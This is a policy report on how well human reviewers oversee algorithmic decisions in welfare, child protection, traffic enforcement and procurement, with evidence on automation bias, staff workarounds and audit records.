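The documents that call for meaningful involvement generally specify that reviewers should be free to disagree, understand how the algorithm works, and weigh all the relevant information. Green finds problems with each condition. Reviewers who are free to disagree often do so badly. In several experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Automation bias also persisted when researchers trained people and explicitly told them to verify the system's output.

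Green gives examples from practice of reviewers trusting a system too much and of reviewers overriding it. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

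The judges show that a reviewer can disagree often and still be a poor safeguard. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), whose research on public-sector decisions is cited in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), use the term "selective adherence" for following an algorithm's advice in some cases and not in others. This becomes dangerous when the choice reflects prejudice. An official who believes that one group cheats more might accept every fraud warning about its members and question the same warning about anyone else. The official's overall override rate could still look normal, so an office has to compare override rates between groups.

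Green's deeper objection is that agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one. This argument is strongest when the reviewer must forecast the future with the same information as the software, and weaker when the reviewer can telephone an employer or read a letter that the software never processed.

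Green also thinks that oversight rules protect the wrong people. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief's and companies' own decisions had given the investigators an unreliable tool. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that its proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight somewhat, but says that how much is an open question.

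### Child welfare workers who departed from the score

Some of the best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from studies of American child welfare agencies, whose staff decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In these studies, a person considers each report, much as under a blanket gate, but the computer supplies a risk score rather than a finished decision.

#### A software fault in Allegheny County

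In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began scoring child welfare cases from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from the home reached 18, the screen labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and staff could skip the investigation only with a supervisor's approval. A software fault then fed wrong data into the model, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score.

The fault created a test that nobody could ethically have run on purpose. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff saw and did in 11,802 cases. They left out those in which the law required an investigation. They found that:

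- Staff investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that carried the label by mistake.
- Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest.
- Staff investigated cases that should have carried the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

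Staff clearly did not just follow the screen, but they were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the mandatory label was a mistake, they still investigated more than half of the families. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since the corrected score is only a prediction. Many of the errors in the scores were also small.

The investigation results suggest that staff often had good reasons for departing from the score. When a displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, more than half of the investigations led the agency to open a case and offer services, compared with 15% of the other investigations in that score range.

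De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two likely reasons for this success. Staff could still look up the original records, which contained the correct data, and they had learned to do the job before the score existed. An office will gradually lose this experience as it hires people who have never worked without the software.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied the same county and compared actual decisions with those the score alone would have produced. The score alone would have led to a 20% difference between the shares of Black and white children investigated, and staff reduced it to 9%. In interviews, staff said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for the tool's limitations. The tool was better than staff at predicting the outcomes its designers had chosen, but staff also had other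 aims. Whether their overrides count as errors therefore depends partly on which outcome the county cares about.

#### Transcripts from Douglas County

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports. The county randomly chose which teams could see a risk score. Those teams discussed each report and reached a view before looking up the score. The average discussion took about 12 minutes.

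The researchers found no significant association between the scores and the decisions. They identified only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. One involved possible physical abuse and a score of 16, and the other involved alleged sexual abuse and a score of 20.

These teams didn't rubber-stamp the score, but they may have used it too little. They accepted scores that matched their view without questioning them and dismissed those in the middle of the range as uninformative. When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away, for example by saying that the tool gave too much weight to a family's history or didn't account for the current allegation. The second criticism was correct, because the tool didn't use the new report. Some of their other assumptions were wrong, such as the belief that parents' criminal records affected the score.

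One team did worry that, because of the score, a supervisor might overturn its decision not to investigate. This is a small example of how disagreeing with a score can have consequences for staff, even though the county told them that the score required no particular action. The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the staff knew that researchers were recording them.

#### A trial that measured children's health

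Neither ignoring a score nor following it is necessarily best for children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether access to a score improved children's health. For 17 months, a Colorado county randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to have a score available or not. A team of about six people discussed each report. When a score was available, the team could choose whether to look at it, and did so in at least 73% of decisions.

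Injury-related hospitalisations fell by 29%, or 6 percentage points, when teams had access to the score. That implies a drop from roughly 21% of children to 15%. The teams investigated about the same share of reports as before. The hospital figures cover only the 3,431 children reported in the first year. The researchers had not planned this restriction in advance, but their main findings also held for the full sample.

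Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with a score paid more attention to information the model lacked, such as new details in the call and which adult had custody. The benefit didn't come from investigating more high-scoring children. The teams also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, without a measurable increase in harm. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did at least as well as the algorithm would have alone, though this comparison is imprecise.

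#### Reconciling the studies with Green

The child welfare studies show that people can use an algorithm without giving up their own judgement, but not that a person can quickly find the errors in a stack of finished decisions. The staff in these studies made the decisions themselves, often in a group, with the records open. In the one county where researchers timed them, they had about 12 minutes to talk. A reviewer who has to check every automated decision may be alone with a proposed refusal and have 3 minutes to approve it.

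The trial also compared having a score with having none, so it can't show how often reviewers catch wrong proposals. Before citing the trial in support of human review, an office should check whether its own reviewers work under similar conditions. If they see only a summary and an approve button, Green's evidence is more relevant.

### What happens when the recommendation comes first

In the child welfare studies, staff generally heard or read the report before they looked at the score. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* isolates the effect of that order in a 2026 simulation of welfare eligibility decisions. Four openly available language models acted as the reviewers instead of people and made 16,070 decisions, while a mathematical model tracked their attention and trust in the algorithm.

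In one version the reviewers formed a provisional view before they saw the algorithm's recommendation, and in the other they saw the recommendation first. Seeing it first reduced the share of errors they corrected in routine cases by 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Greater accuracy by the algorithm in routine cases also made reviewers rely on it more in unusual ones, but only when they saw its recommendation first. This fits the idea that reviewers can become careless with hard cases when the algorithm has done well on easy ones.

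Redirecting reviewers' attention did not reliably help applicants with missing documents or income from gig work. An independent first view therefore doesn't make up for missing evidence.

The simulation's results suggest what to test, but they don't estimate how officials behave. Even a small effect would matter. If seeing the proposal first lowered human reviewers' detection rate by 16.7 percentage points in the example office, the blanket gate would correct 40 errors a month instead of 90. An office can measure the effect cheaply by showing some reviewers the case before the proposal and giving both groups cases with known errors.

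### Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras

Every fine from Queensland's roadside cameras needs human approval. Image-recognition software flags photos of drivers who may be holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt properly. An employee of the contractor that runs the cameras checks each flagged photo. If the employee thinks it shows an offence, two officials at the state's revenue office review it and decide whether to issue a fine. The driver can contest the fine in court.

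The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the numbers for 2024. The rejection rates follow from them.

| Stage | Entered the stage | Went further | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 208.4 million assessments | 2.7 million | 98.7% |
| Contractor's employee | 2.7 million | 137,000 | 94.9% |
| Two revenue officials | 137,000 | 114,000 fines | 16.8% |

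Queensland, like Scotland's benefit system, automates only the outcome that favours the person, so no official needs to approve the result when the software finds no offence.

Unusually, about 19 of every 20 photos that the contractor's employees review go no further. An employee who approved photos by habit would send the revenue office so many bad cases that the problem would be obvious. The more likely habit is to reject too readily, which lets some offenders go but doesn't fine innocent drivers. By contrast, five out of six cases that reach the revenue officials lead to a fine, so habitual approval could do harm at this stage, and Queensland has put a second official there.

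This gate is practical partly because a photo takes little time to check. At an assumed 10 seconds each, the contractor's 2.7 million checks would take 7,500 hours a year. If each took 15 minutes, like a careful benefit review in the example office, they would take 675,000 hours. Queensland's arrangement is therefore a good model for parking fines or toll charges, but not for disability assessments.

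The 16.8% shows that the officials don't approve every case, but it doesn't show how many wrong fines they miss or how many real offences they reject. They might, for example, discard a blurred photo of a real offence and approve a clear one of a driver holding a wallet. The counts also don't show whether the second official judges cases independently or mostly goes along with the first.

Queensland's figures have other limits. The 114,000 fines include some that the state later withdrew. The software can assess the same photo for both offences, so the 208.4 million figure can count the same car more than once. The figures also don't include the number of offences the software missed, although the transport department compares the software's results with human assessments every week. The Queensland Audit Office also found that the department had not yet carried out a full ethical risk assessment,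 so it didn't know whether its safeguards covered every risk.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

The same problem appears wherever software repeatedly asks people for permission. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks in several steps, such as reading and changing files or sending messages. Many ask the user for approval before certain actions. Mitchell and colleagues describe how users who repeatedly answer these requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem developers call approval fatigue.

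In 2026, Anthropic and Perplexity responded to a consultation on the security of AI agents by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency. Both said that approval fatigue is a core weakness of asking users to approve each action. Microsoft argued in its own response that only actions that are uncertain or have a larger impact should go to a person.

The companies have a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, so their evidence deserves some caution. But they are also admitting that a safeguard in their own products can fail. In Anthropic's data on how people use its agents, experienced users more often let the agent act without asking, but they also interrupt it more often. They seem to monitor the agent instead of routinely approving its actions.

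A public body can't simply copy users who monitor an agent and interrupt it. Those users are watching their own tasks and will usually notice if the result is useless, but an official who approves someone else's benefit refusal may never hear what happened to that person. Monitoring also doesn't satisfy a law that requires a person to make each decision.

### Designing a review that people can perform

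#### A first view before the recommendation

The office can ask reviewers to record a provisional decision before they see the software's proposal. Green cites experiments in which such prompts improved decisions made with an algorithm. Cheng and colleagues report a similar practice in Allegheny County, where the caseworker makes a recommendation before running the score and the supervisor sees both before deciding.

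Forming a first view takes longer than checking an answer, because the reviewer has to assess the case. With 3 minutes per file, a reviewer could form a first view on one question at most, such as whether the income in the documents is below the limit. A full first view is more realistic for decisions with high exposure.

One possible disadvantage, which the Douglas County transcripts suggest, is that people who have already made up their minds may explain away a correct recommendation. In an office where the software is right 97% of the time, that could create many new errors. When the reviewer's answer differs from the software's, the reviewer should therefore have to identify the fact or rule that explains the difference. Reviewers need the original documents for this, as the staff in Allegheny did, because a summary may repeat the software's mistake.

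#### Protected time

Managers should set aside time for review rather than expect staff to fit it between telephone calls. They should also avoid hourly approval targets, since the easiest way to meet them is to read less. If the queue grows, the office should add staff or send fewer cases to review so that reviewers don't start skimming. Limits on consecutive cases also help, as models of reviewer fatigue suggest.

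Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff, teaching them to recognise fatigue and preserving their knowledge of the underlying work. A simple way to preserve that knowledge is to have reviewers decide some cases from the beginning, without a proposal.

Training alone is unlikely to be enough. Green's review concludes that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the US military academy, were less prone to automation bias than a similar sample of the general public, but the experiment concerned military decisions, and cadets may differ from other people in ways unrelated to their training.

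*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) proposes deliberate obstacles for high-risk decisions. The system would impose a delay and require the reviewer to ask for more evidence, check where the information came from or write down a reason before approving. Competitive pressure makes companies unlikely to add these obstacles on their own, so the paper suggests that governments require them when buying software. The obstacles should be rare, because if all 10,000 decisions in the example office came with a compulsory question, reviewers would soon answer it as automatically as they now click "approve".

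#### An easy route to reject

Rejecting a proposal should take no more effort than approving it. If the office wants written reasons, it should ask for them for approvals as well as rejections. Reviewers also need a way to say that the file doesn't contain enough evidence, because otherwise they must either approve a doubtful decision or claim to know that it is wrong. Managers shouldn't treat a reasonable override as a mistake just because someone later reverses it.

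Making rejection easy will probably increase wrongful reversals as well as corrections. The office can limit wrongful reversals by sending each rejected proposal to a second official before anything changes. Under the assumed rates, the example office's blanket gate produces 187 overrides a month, and more than half of them (97) are wrongful reversals. A second examination of 15 minutes each would take about 47 hours a month, less than a tenth of the reviewers' time.

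## How staff work around heavy approval rules

Reviewers can only judge the cases that reach them, as caseworkers submit them. Extra approvals take caseworkers time, so some look for a workaround, a way to get work done while avoiding a required check or reducing it to a formality. A caseworker can keep a case from the reviewer, or a reviewer can approve it without examining it. An official may do this to hide a favour for a friend or to get a family its rent money before the weekend.

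### Six kinds of workaround

| Workaround | Why it attracts staff | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Entering data that gives the wanted result | The worker gets the outcome without asking anyone | Values just past a cut-off; entries that change several times before submission |
| Splitting a case to stay under a threshold | Each part escapes review | Several payments to one person within days; too many amounts just below the limit |
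| Choosing a less-checked procedure | Fewer steps, and fewer mistakes for an auditor to find | A growing share of exceptions, such as "urgent" cases |
| Approving in batches | The queue disappears and the team meets its target | Many approvals within seconds of each other |
| Sharing credentials | Work continues while the approver is away | Approvals during someone's leave, or from two places at once |
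| Using tools the agency hasn't approved | They are quicker or better than the official ones | Little in the case file; web traffic to outside services |

None of these traces proves misconduct. A reviewer may read 40 files in the morning and approve them all just before lunch, so the office also needs to log when the reviewer opened each file.

Sharing login details is harder to excuse. If a supervisor goes on leave and a colleague approves cases with her password, the record lists her as the approver even though she never saw the files. A claimant who asks who made the decision will get the wrong answer. The office can remove much of the temptation by appointing a deputy with a separate login.

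### Finding the entry that gives the right answer

Caseworkers in Ontario Works, the Canadian province's income assistance programme, enter clients' details into case management software that helps determine the decision. In *Displacement as Regulation*, Raso (2017) interprets such software as an attempt to turn caseworkers into data entry clerks, but found that they had instead become experts in translating a client's circumstances into data. They learned which inputs produced a decision closer to their own view of the client's needs and the law. Their colleagues knew about this practice, but programme managers, auditors and clients couldn't see it.

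A hypothetical case shows why this kind of workaround is hard to detect. A claimant sleeps on her sister's sofa, and the form offers only "lives alone" and "shares a household", which lead to different payments. The caseworker picks the answer that leads to the payment she thinks the law intends. Neither answer is clearly false, so an auditor finds a valid entry and a correct calculation.

Some of this discretion is unavoidable. *The Space in the Rules* (2015) examines how the programme's case managers dealt with complex and contradictory directives. When two directives conflict, no entry can satisfy both, so the case manager has to choose. Raso's study is qualitative, so it can't show how often case managers did this or whether their decisions were better than those the software would otherwise have produced.

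#### Repair work in child welfare

Saxena and Guha (2023) describe both the benefits and the damage in more detail in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*. They spent two years studying a private, non-profit agency that provides child welfare services for Wisconsin, and their research included 80 team meetings and 20 interviews. The agency's caseworkers had to complete an assessment called CANS, which has 104 items on a foster child's needs and strengths. The designers of CANS meant it to help professionals discuss a child's care, but the state also used an algorithm based on it to recommend mental health services, determine the level of foster care and set the payment to foster parents.

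Caseworkers edited the scores for several reasons:

- One child fell into severe depression every holiday season, and a foster parent had to leave work to provide full-time care. CANS considered only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the scores in advance.
- Staff repeated the assessment every six months, and the payment fell if the child's behaviour improved. Foster parents who helped a child recover therefore lost money, and higher scores could keep a good placement going.
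- The algorithm could recommend a residential centre that had no room. Staff then changed the scores to fit a home that was available, even if it was poorly equipped for the child.
- Some foster parents demanded what they had received for an earlier child. A supervisor gave the example of $1,500 and said that case managers came under pressure to score children higher.

Saxena and Guha call much of this "repair work", the extra labour of restoring a process the algorithm has disrupted. A programme director at the agency rejected the idea that staff were gaming the system and compared CANS to any other policy, which staff interpret and "bend" to make it work for people.

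The director has a point about the child who was ill every winter. The rule looked only at the past month, the staff knew the illness would return, and the child could have lost a stable home if they had followed the rule. But false scoring also sent some children to therapy they didn't need, which an underfunded system had to pay for, and left the agency with data that no longer described the children. Policymakers had expected payments to fall as children improved, but the agency's data specialists described cases in which payments kept rising.

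Saxena and Guha did not count the edited scores, and they mostly interviewed experienced staff at one agency. CANS scores also determine payments and placements rather than whether a case goes to a reviewer. The findings still apply fairly directly to approval gates, because a reviewer who sees only the edited scores will find nothing wrong with the proposal. A trigger trained on these scores will also learn the staff's adjustments, and may rate a case as safe because someone made it look ordinary.

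Even a workaround that helps one client is unfair to others. A client whose caseworker knows what to enter gets the money, while a client with the same needs and a new caseworker may not. Neither can challenge a practice they don't know about. A workaround that protects clients is therefore a good reason to change the rule rather than rely on the workaround permanently.

### Contracts that stop just below a threshold

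Stronger evidence of cause and effect comes from public procurement, where researchers can compare thousands of purchases. Officials make these purchasing decisions without an automated system proposing the answer. The studies can show how officials respond to thresholds and checks, but the percentages they report won't apply to a benefits office.

*Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) studies a Czech reform that let public bodies choose in advance which firms could compete for contracts below a new value threshold. The reform gave officials who preferred certain firms a reason to keep a contract's value under the threshold.

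One way to detect workarounds is to look for bunching, an unusual number of cases just below a limit. Suppose an office normally makes about 100 payments in each £100 band around £1,000. It introduces a review for payments of £1,000 or more, then finds 140 payments between £900 and £999 and only 60 between £1,000 and £1,099. About 40 payments have probably moved below the limit. The totals don't show which of the 140 payments these are, or whether staff split them, reduced them or delayed part of the money.

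Palguta and Pertold found bunching just below the thresholds in contracts for construction and services, and less of it in contracts for goods. Manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to firms that could hide their owners. The reform created the thresholds, so the pattern is hard to attribute to a general liking for round numbers. But hidden ownership doesn't prove corruption, and a threefold increase may start from a low level. The study also concerns thresholds for open competition, so it shows how officials avoid a safeguard rather than an individual reviewer.

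Italian officials also kept contract values below a threshold, with less worrying results. A VoxEU column suggests that getting around very strict rules may improve procurement as well as allow abuse. The underlying study found that manipulated contracts for public works attracted fewer bidders but had shorter delays and smaller cost overruns. Outcomes worsened after a reform that reduced the manipulation. An office that finds cases bunched just below a threshold should therefore examine how they turned out before assuming that staff were dishonest or that a stricter rule would help.

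Bunching requires officials to know where the threshold is. Chile's national audit office, the Comptroller, used secret scores in 2011 and 2012 to help choose which public bodies to audit. Researchers found no sign that bodies had manipulated their scores to fall below the cut-offs. A benefits office could also keep a risk score's cut-off confidential, but staff may work it out by noticing which cases come back. Claimants and courts also have a stronger case for knowing the rules than a public body has for knowing why an auditor chose it.

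### Choosing the procedure with fewer checks

Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, used the Chilean cut-offs to measure how audits affect later purchases. Public bodies in Chile can buy through an open auction or, if they give one of 21 justifications, directly from a supplier. The government wanted more auctions, and the Comptroller expected its audits to encourage them, but the audits led public bodies to use fewer.

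Gerardino and colleagues compared bodies just above a cut-off with otherwise similar bodies just below it. Those above were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited. Their share of spending through auctions was 6.9 to 8.9 points lower, and their share of direct contracts was 6.1 to 7.7 points higher. Being above the cut-off only sometimes led to an audit, so the effect of an actual audit should be larger than these figures. Simple scaling gives 34 to 49 points, but the researchers warn that this estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

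More than half of the shift came from contracts that officials justified as emergencies. These contracts normally made up about 1% of spending, and their share rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. Total spending and the mix of products hardly changed, which suggests officials were buying the same things through a different process. Competition fell, and more contracts went to small firms, local firms and existing suppliers. Prices also rose for the products where the researchers could compare them.

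The audit checklist is a likely explanation. It had 53 possible checks aimed especially at auctions but only 4 to 7 for direct contracts. If each check had a 2% chance of finding a mistake, 53 checks would find at least one in about 66% of auctions, and 7 checks would find at least one in about 13% of direct contracts. Auditors don't apply every check in practice, but when the Comptroller recorded the details of 105 audited contracts for the researchers, auctions had undergone more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts, and auditors had found twice as many infractions in them.

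Officials had good reason to care about these infractions, even though formal penalties were rare. In a later survey of 213 procurement officers, 73% considered the overall consequences, including damage to their careers and reputations, at least as bad as losing 5% of their income for a year. Only 27% of those invited answered, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain.

The main result applies to bodies the Comptroller rated medium-risk, and the effect roughly halved in the second year, possibly because the other bodies had learned the same lesson from their own audits or from colleagues. The study concerns audits rather than approval gates, but caseworkers may face the same choice as the officials in it. If a full assessment needs three signatures and an interim payment needs none, an office should expect more interim payments.

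### Unapproved AI tools

Staff can also work outside the official system, for example by pasting a claimant's letter into a public chatbot and copying the summary back into the file. The reviewer then approves a case without knowing that an AI tool helped prepare it.

Government staff commonly use AI tools that their organisation hasn't sanctioned. In a 2026 Thomson Reuters survey, about 27% of government professionals said they did so, compared with 34% of professionals across industries. KPMG (2025) found that half of the Canadian public servants who use AI in their jobs rely on publicly available tools, while only 22% of public sector organisations had adopted AI. The KPMG and Thomson Reuters figures aren't directly comparable, since an employer may permit a public tool.

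Heavy approval rules could well be a cause. If an agency takes six months to approve a tool and a free chatbot takes a minute to open, some employees won't wait. But these surveys don't test that explanation, because they measure use at one point in time rather than before and after an agency tightens or relaxes its rules. The lower figure in government doesn't disprove it either, because government employees do different work and may be less willing to admit breaking a rule.

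Other explanations fit the surveys at least as well. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* notes that unapproved use continues even where agencies provide authorised tools. The approved tools may be worse. The Journal of Accountancy reports a survey across sectors in which 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said these fully met their needs. Among employees who used unapproved tools, three-quarters admitted sharing possibly sensitive information with them. Yet 57% said their direct managers knew about the use, so managers' tolerance probably plays a part too.

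Some staff may not know what the rules are. Kiteworks' *Shadow AI Crisis* cites an international survey in which public servants most often asked for clear guidance (38%), easier tools (36%) and assurance about data privacy (34%). In the same survey, 46% of British civil servants complained of a lack of clear direction from leaders, according to Kiteworks' *U.K. Government AI Adoption*. Kiteworks sells security products and Google sponsored the survey, so both companies have an interest in the subject. Still, an agency would waste effort if it sped up its approval process when it needed to write clear rules, or the reverse.

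The evidence therefore shows that unapproved use exists alongside approval rules, not that the rules cause it. An agency could test for a causal link by promising a decision on new tools within two weeks in half of its departments, chosen at random, and keeping the existing process in the rest. If visits to outside AI services fell more in the departments with the faster process, slow approval would be at least part of the cause. Both groups would need the same guidance and approved tools, or the agency couldn't tell which change had reduced the visits.

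Purchasing rules can also let some AI tools go unreviewed. Forrester warns that cheap ones can escape the central IT department's usual safety checks. A tool's price is a poor guide to how much sensitive data it could expose, since staff can enter a complete medical file into a free chatbot.

### Which design is easier to work around

When every automated decision needs approval, caseworkers have little reason to split a payment, because each part would still be reviewed. The pressure falls on reviewers, who can approve decisions in batches without examining each one. When only risky decisions need approval, caseworkers have a reason to split payments into parts that don't trigger a review.

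Suppose staff in the example office keep 500 of the 2,000 selected cases away from reviewers, by changing an entry or splitting a payment. What this costs depends on which cases they divert:

| The 500 diverted cases | Errors among them | Errors that reviewers still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that staff rightly believe to be sound | 9 | 128 |
| A typical mix of selected cases | 45 | 101 |
| Cases that staff would rather nobody examined | 90 | 68 |

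Without any diversion, reviewers would correct 135 errors. In the first row, the office loses very little and 500 claimants get a faster decision. In the last row, the risk-triggered gate corrects fewer errors than the blanket gate, which corrects 90 if reviewers work as planned.

When every decision needs approval, reviewers may approve some cases without opening them. If they do this for a quarter of all cases, they see only 225 of the 300 errors and correct about 68. They could recover much of that loss by spending the saved time on the other cases. A reviewer who skips the files that look safe and reads the doubtful ones carefully is in effect using a personal rule for choosing which cases to review. That rule may be sensible, but nobody has tested it, and each reviewer may use a different one. If the law requires a person to make every decision, as the merit-staffing rules for some American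 benefits do, the skipped cases are also a legal problem that the approval record hides.

Workarounds are also easier to detect under the blanket gate, provided somebody reads the log. Batch approval leaves a pattern in the log of a few reviewers, which a manager can check in an afternoon. A diverted case looks like thousands of other unreviewed cases, and the office may find it only by linking payments or examining the original documents.

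Both designs depend on how the office defines its categories. If every refusal needs approval, an official can avoid the approval step by persuading the claimant to withdraw the application. There is then no refusal to review, and the claimant may also lose the right to appeal. An office that starts requiring approval for refusals should therefore check whether withdrawals and unfinished claims rise.

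### What happens when officials need less approval

One response to workarounds is to require fewer approvals, but managers may fear that officials will abuse the freedom. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The allocation of authority in organizations*, tested this response in a field experiment on procurement in Punjab, Pakistan, where purchasing officers needed approval from monitors at a separate government office. The experiment moved some authority from the monitors to a randomly chosen group of officers. These officers could make small cash purchases without prior approval, and their monitors had to work from a fixed list of documents instead of deciding what to demand. The experiment also offered some officers bonuses for good performance.

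The sample covered 600 officers in 26 districts. Greater authority alone reduced the prices they paid by 9%, with no loss of quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall, but they reduced prices where the monitor did not cause delays. A likely reason is that an officer can't earn a bonus for finding a good price if the offer expires while a monitor holds the file.

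The results suggest that an approval can waste more money than it saves when the approver is slow or uses the power badly. They don't show that approval is generally harmful, because the officers were buying goods whose prices researchers could compare, and the monitors kept part of their authority. The experiment measured prices and quality rather than workarounds, so it can't show whether staff who need fewer approvals avoid the remaining ones less often. A benefits office could easily adopt the fixed list of documents, and caseworkers are less likely to dread a review if they know in advance what the reviewer may ask for.

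### Removing the reasons for workarounds

#### Add up linked cases

An office can make splitting payments pointless by applying the threshold to a household's total. If payments of £1,000 or more need review, the system can add up a household's payments over the past 30 days and hold the one that brings the total to £1,000. The second of two £600 payments would then need review. The total will sometimes include unrelated payments, such as a funeral grant and a winter fuel payment, so reviewers should be able to clear these quickly. Staff could still avoid review by waiting until day 31 to make the second payment, but the office can detect this by occasionally checking a longer period.

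Officials may also avoid review by changing the limit that triggers it. IACRC's *Red Flag*, from a guide for corruption investigators, gives the example of project officials who raise the limit for contracts awarded without competition from $50,000 to $100,000. Any change to a trigger should therefore need approval from someone outside the unit it applies to.

#### Provide a fast route and check it

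If the normal queue takes a week and a claimant faces eviction tomorrow, a caseworker will be strongly tempted to avoid the queue. An official fast route lets the caseworker help without falsifying anything. Where the law allows it, the office can pay urgent awards at once and review them within a few days. If the office sent 100 cases a month this way, reviewing each for 15 minutes would take 25 of its 500 reviewer hours. Where the law requires a person to decide first, the office needs a reviewer on duty instead. Refusals and cuts shouldn't take effect before review under this route, because applying them sooner doesn't help the claimant.

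The Chilean emergencies show how easily an urgent route can become the normal one. A caseworker who marks a payment as urgent should have to state what would happen if it waited, and a reviewer should check that reason as well as the amount. The office can also compare how often teams mark cases as urgent. If one team does so for 2% of its cases and another for 15%, a manager should find out whether the difference comes from the claimants they serve.

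#### Make the careful procedure safe to use

Gerardino and colleagues suggest ways to stop audits from punishing officials who choose the more demanding procedure. Auditors could check only a sample of the steps in that procedure, examine the shorter procedure in more depth, or audit more cases that used the shorter one. They could also reduce penalties for small mistakes in a procedure otherwise followed correctly. In a benefits office, a missing date in a full assessment would then count for less than an unjustified decision to skip the assessment.

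#### Ask staff where the rule fails

Staff already know which rules they can't follow. Two-thirds of British officials in one survey wanted more say in how their organisation introduces AI, according to *Civil servants should be more involved in shaping AI adoption, report says* (Markson, 2026). A manager could start by asking each team which entry it most often has to adjust to get a sensible result. Staff will answer honestly only if they won't be punished for it, so the office should promise not to discipline anyone for a reported workaround unless the person used it for private gain.

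The agency that Saxena and Guha studied needed to give staff a place to record that a child would probably become ill in December, and to stop cutting the foster payment as soon as the child improved. Those changes would have given caseworkers less reason to invent scores. They wouldn't have created more foster homes, so some staff would still have adjusted scores to fit the places available.

The same agency also developed its own tool, 7ei, which staff accepted much more readily. Teams used it to discuss seven aspects of a child's situation, such as relationships and the support available to carers, and supervisors tracked changes over time. The tool didn't determine placements or payments, so staff had little to gain from false entries. The agency had to invest heavily in training and meetings, and Saxena and Guha did not test the tool against a comparison group.

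## Recording the reviewer's judgement so that an audit can rely on it

A manager can notice batch approvals or a borrowed password only if the office has stored details of each approval. A judgement record is what the office stores about a reviewer's decision, such as who made it, when, on what evidence and why. It forms part of the audit trail, and the people who depend on it, such as auditors months later or a court several years later, usually know nothing else about the case. Much of the evidence on how far they can trust such records comes from police stops and tax penalties, where one person made the original decision and another approved it.

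### Five tests of a record

Suppose an official approves the refusal of a housing benefit claim, and the claimant appeals a year later. The record will help the tribunal only as far as it passes five tests:

1. **Is it complete?** Every decision that takes effect needs a record, including those that staff approve on paper while the system is down.
2. **Did the reviewer make it at the time?** If the official writes down a reason after the appeal arrives, the office has a defence of the decision, not evidence of how anyone reached it.
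3. **Does it name the right person?** It should identify whoever examined the file, not the colleague whose login was open.
4. **Does it give the real reasons?** "Income too high" is a false reason if the official never looked at the payslips, even if the income really was too high.
5. **Does it preserve the evidence the reviewer saw?** If the claimant uploads another payslip the next day, the file contains a document that the official didn't have.

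What the reviewer enters affects mainly the test about reasons:

| Entry | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A click on "approve" | Someone using this login approved this case at this time | Whether anyone read the file |
| A choice from a menu | Which of the available reasons the reviewer picked | Whether the real reason was on the menu |
| One sentence | The reviewer could name a fact that matters in this case, if the sentence is specific | How the reviewer dealt with evidence that pointed the other way |
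| A full written reason | An account of the decision that someone else can check against the file | Whether the reasoning came before the decision, and who wrote it |

None of these entries shows which documents were on the screen. The software has to store that itself.

### Short entries and long ones

The main argument for a light record is that it saves time. If reviewers in the example office spent 3 minutes writing a reason for each of 10,000 decisions, they would use all 500 of their hours and have none left for reading. In practice, they would probably write from memory at the end of the day or paste in yesterday's paragraph. A pasted paragraph is worse than a click because an auditor may mistake it for evidence that the reviewer thought about the case. Length is also a poor sign of effort now that a language model can write a plausible paragraph about a particular claimant in seconds.

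A light record, such as a click, doesn't show whether the reviewer studied the file for ten minutes or not at all. Logging how long the file was open helps a little, but the reviewer may not have read it. Requiring reviewers to write down the evidence they relied on may also improve the decision, because a reviewer who has to name the payslip that settles the case has to find it first.

The New York police provide useful evidence on whether people decide differently when they must explain themselves, though no software proposed the decisions there. An office that reviews AI proposals could test this itself by randomly assigning reviewers different forms and measuring how long they take, how many entries they leave out and how many known errors they catch.

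### Missing reports in New York

American police may briefly stop a person they reasonably suspect of a crime, and may frisk them for weapons if they have grounds to think the person is armed. A federal court found that New York's police department (NYPD) was stopping and frisking people unconstitutionally. The court ordered officers to complete a report for every stop and appointed a monitor to check compliance.

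An audit that only reads filed reports will miss stops that officers never reported. The NYPD Monitor's *NYPD Underreporting of Terry Stops Report* (2024) describes how the monitor's team looks for them. The team watches a sample of body-camera videos, decides which encounters were stops, and checks whether each has a report. According to the NYPD Monitor's *Monitor's Twenty-Fourth Report* (2025), officers had filed no report for about 38% of the stops in these audits between 2022 and 2024.

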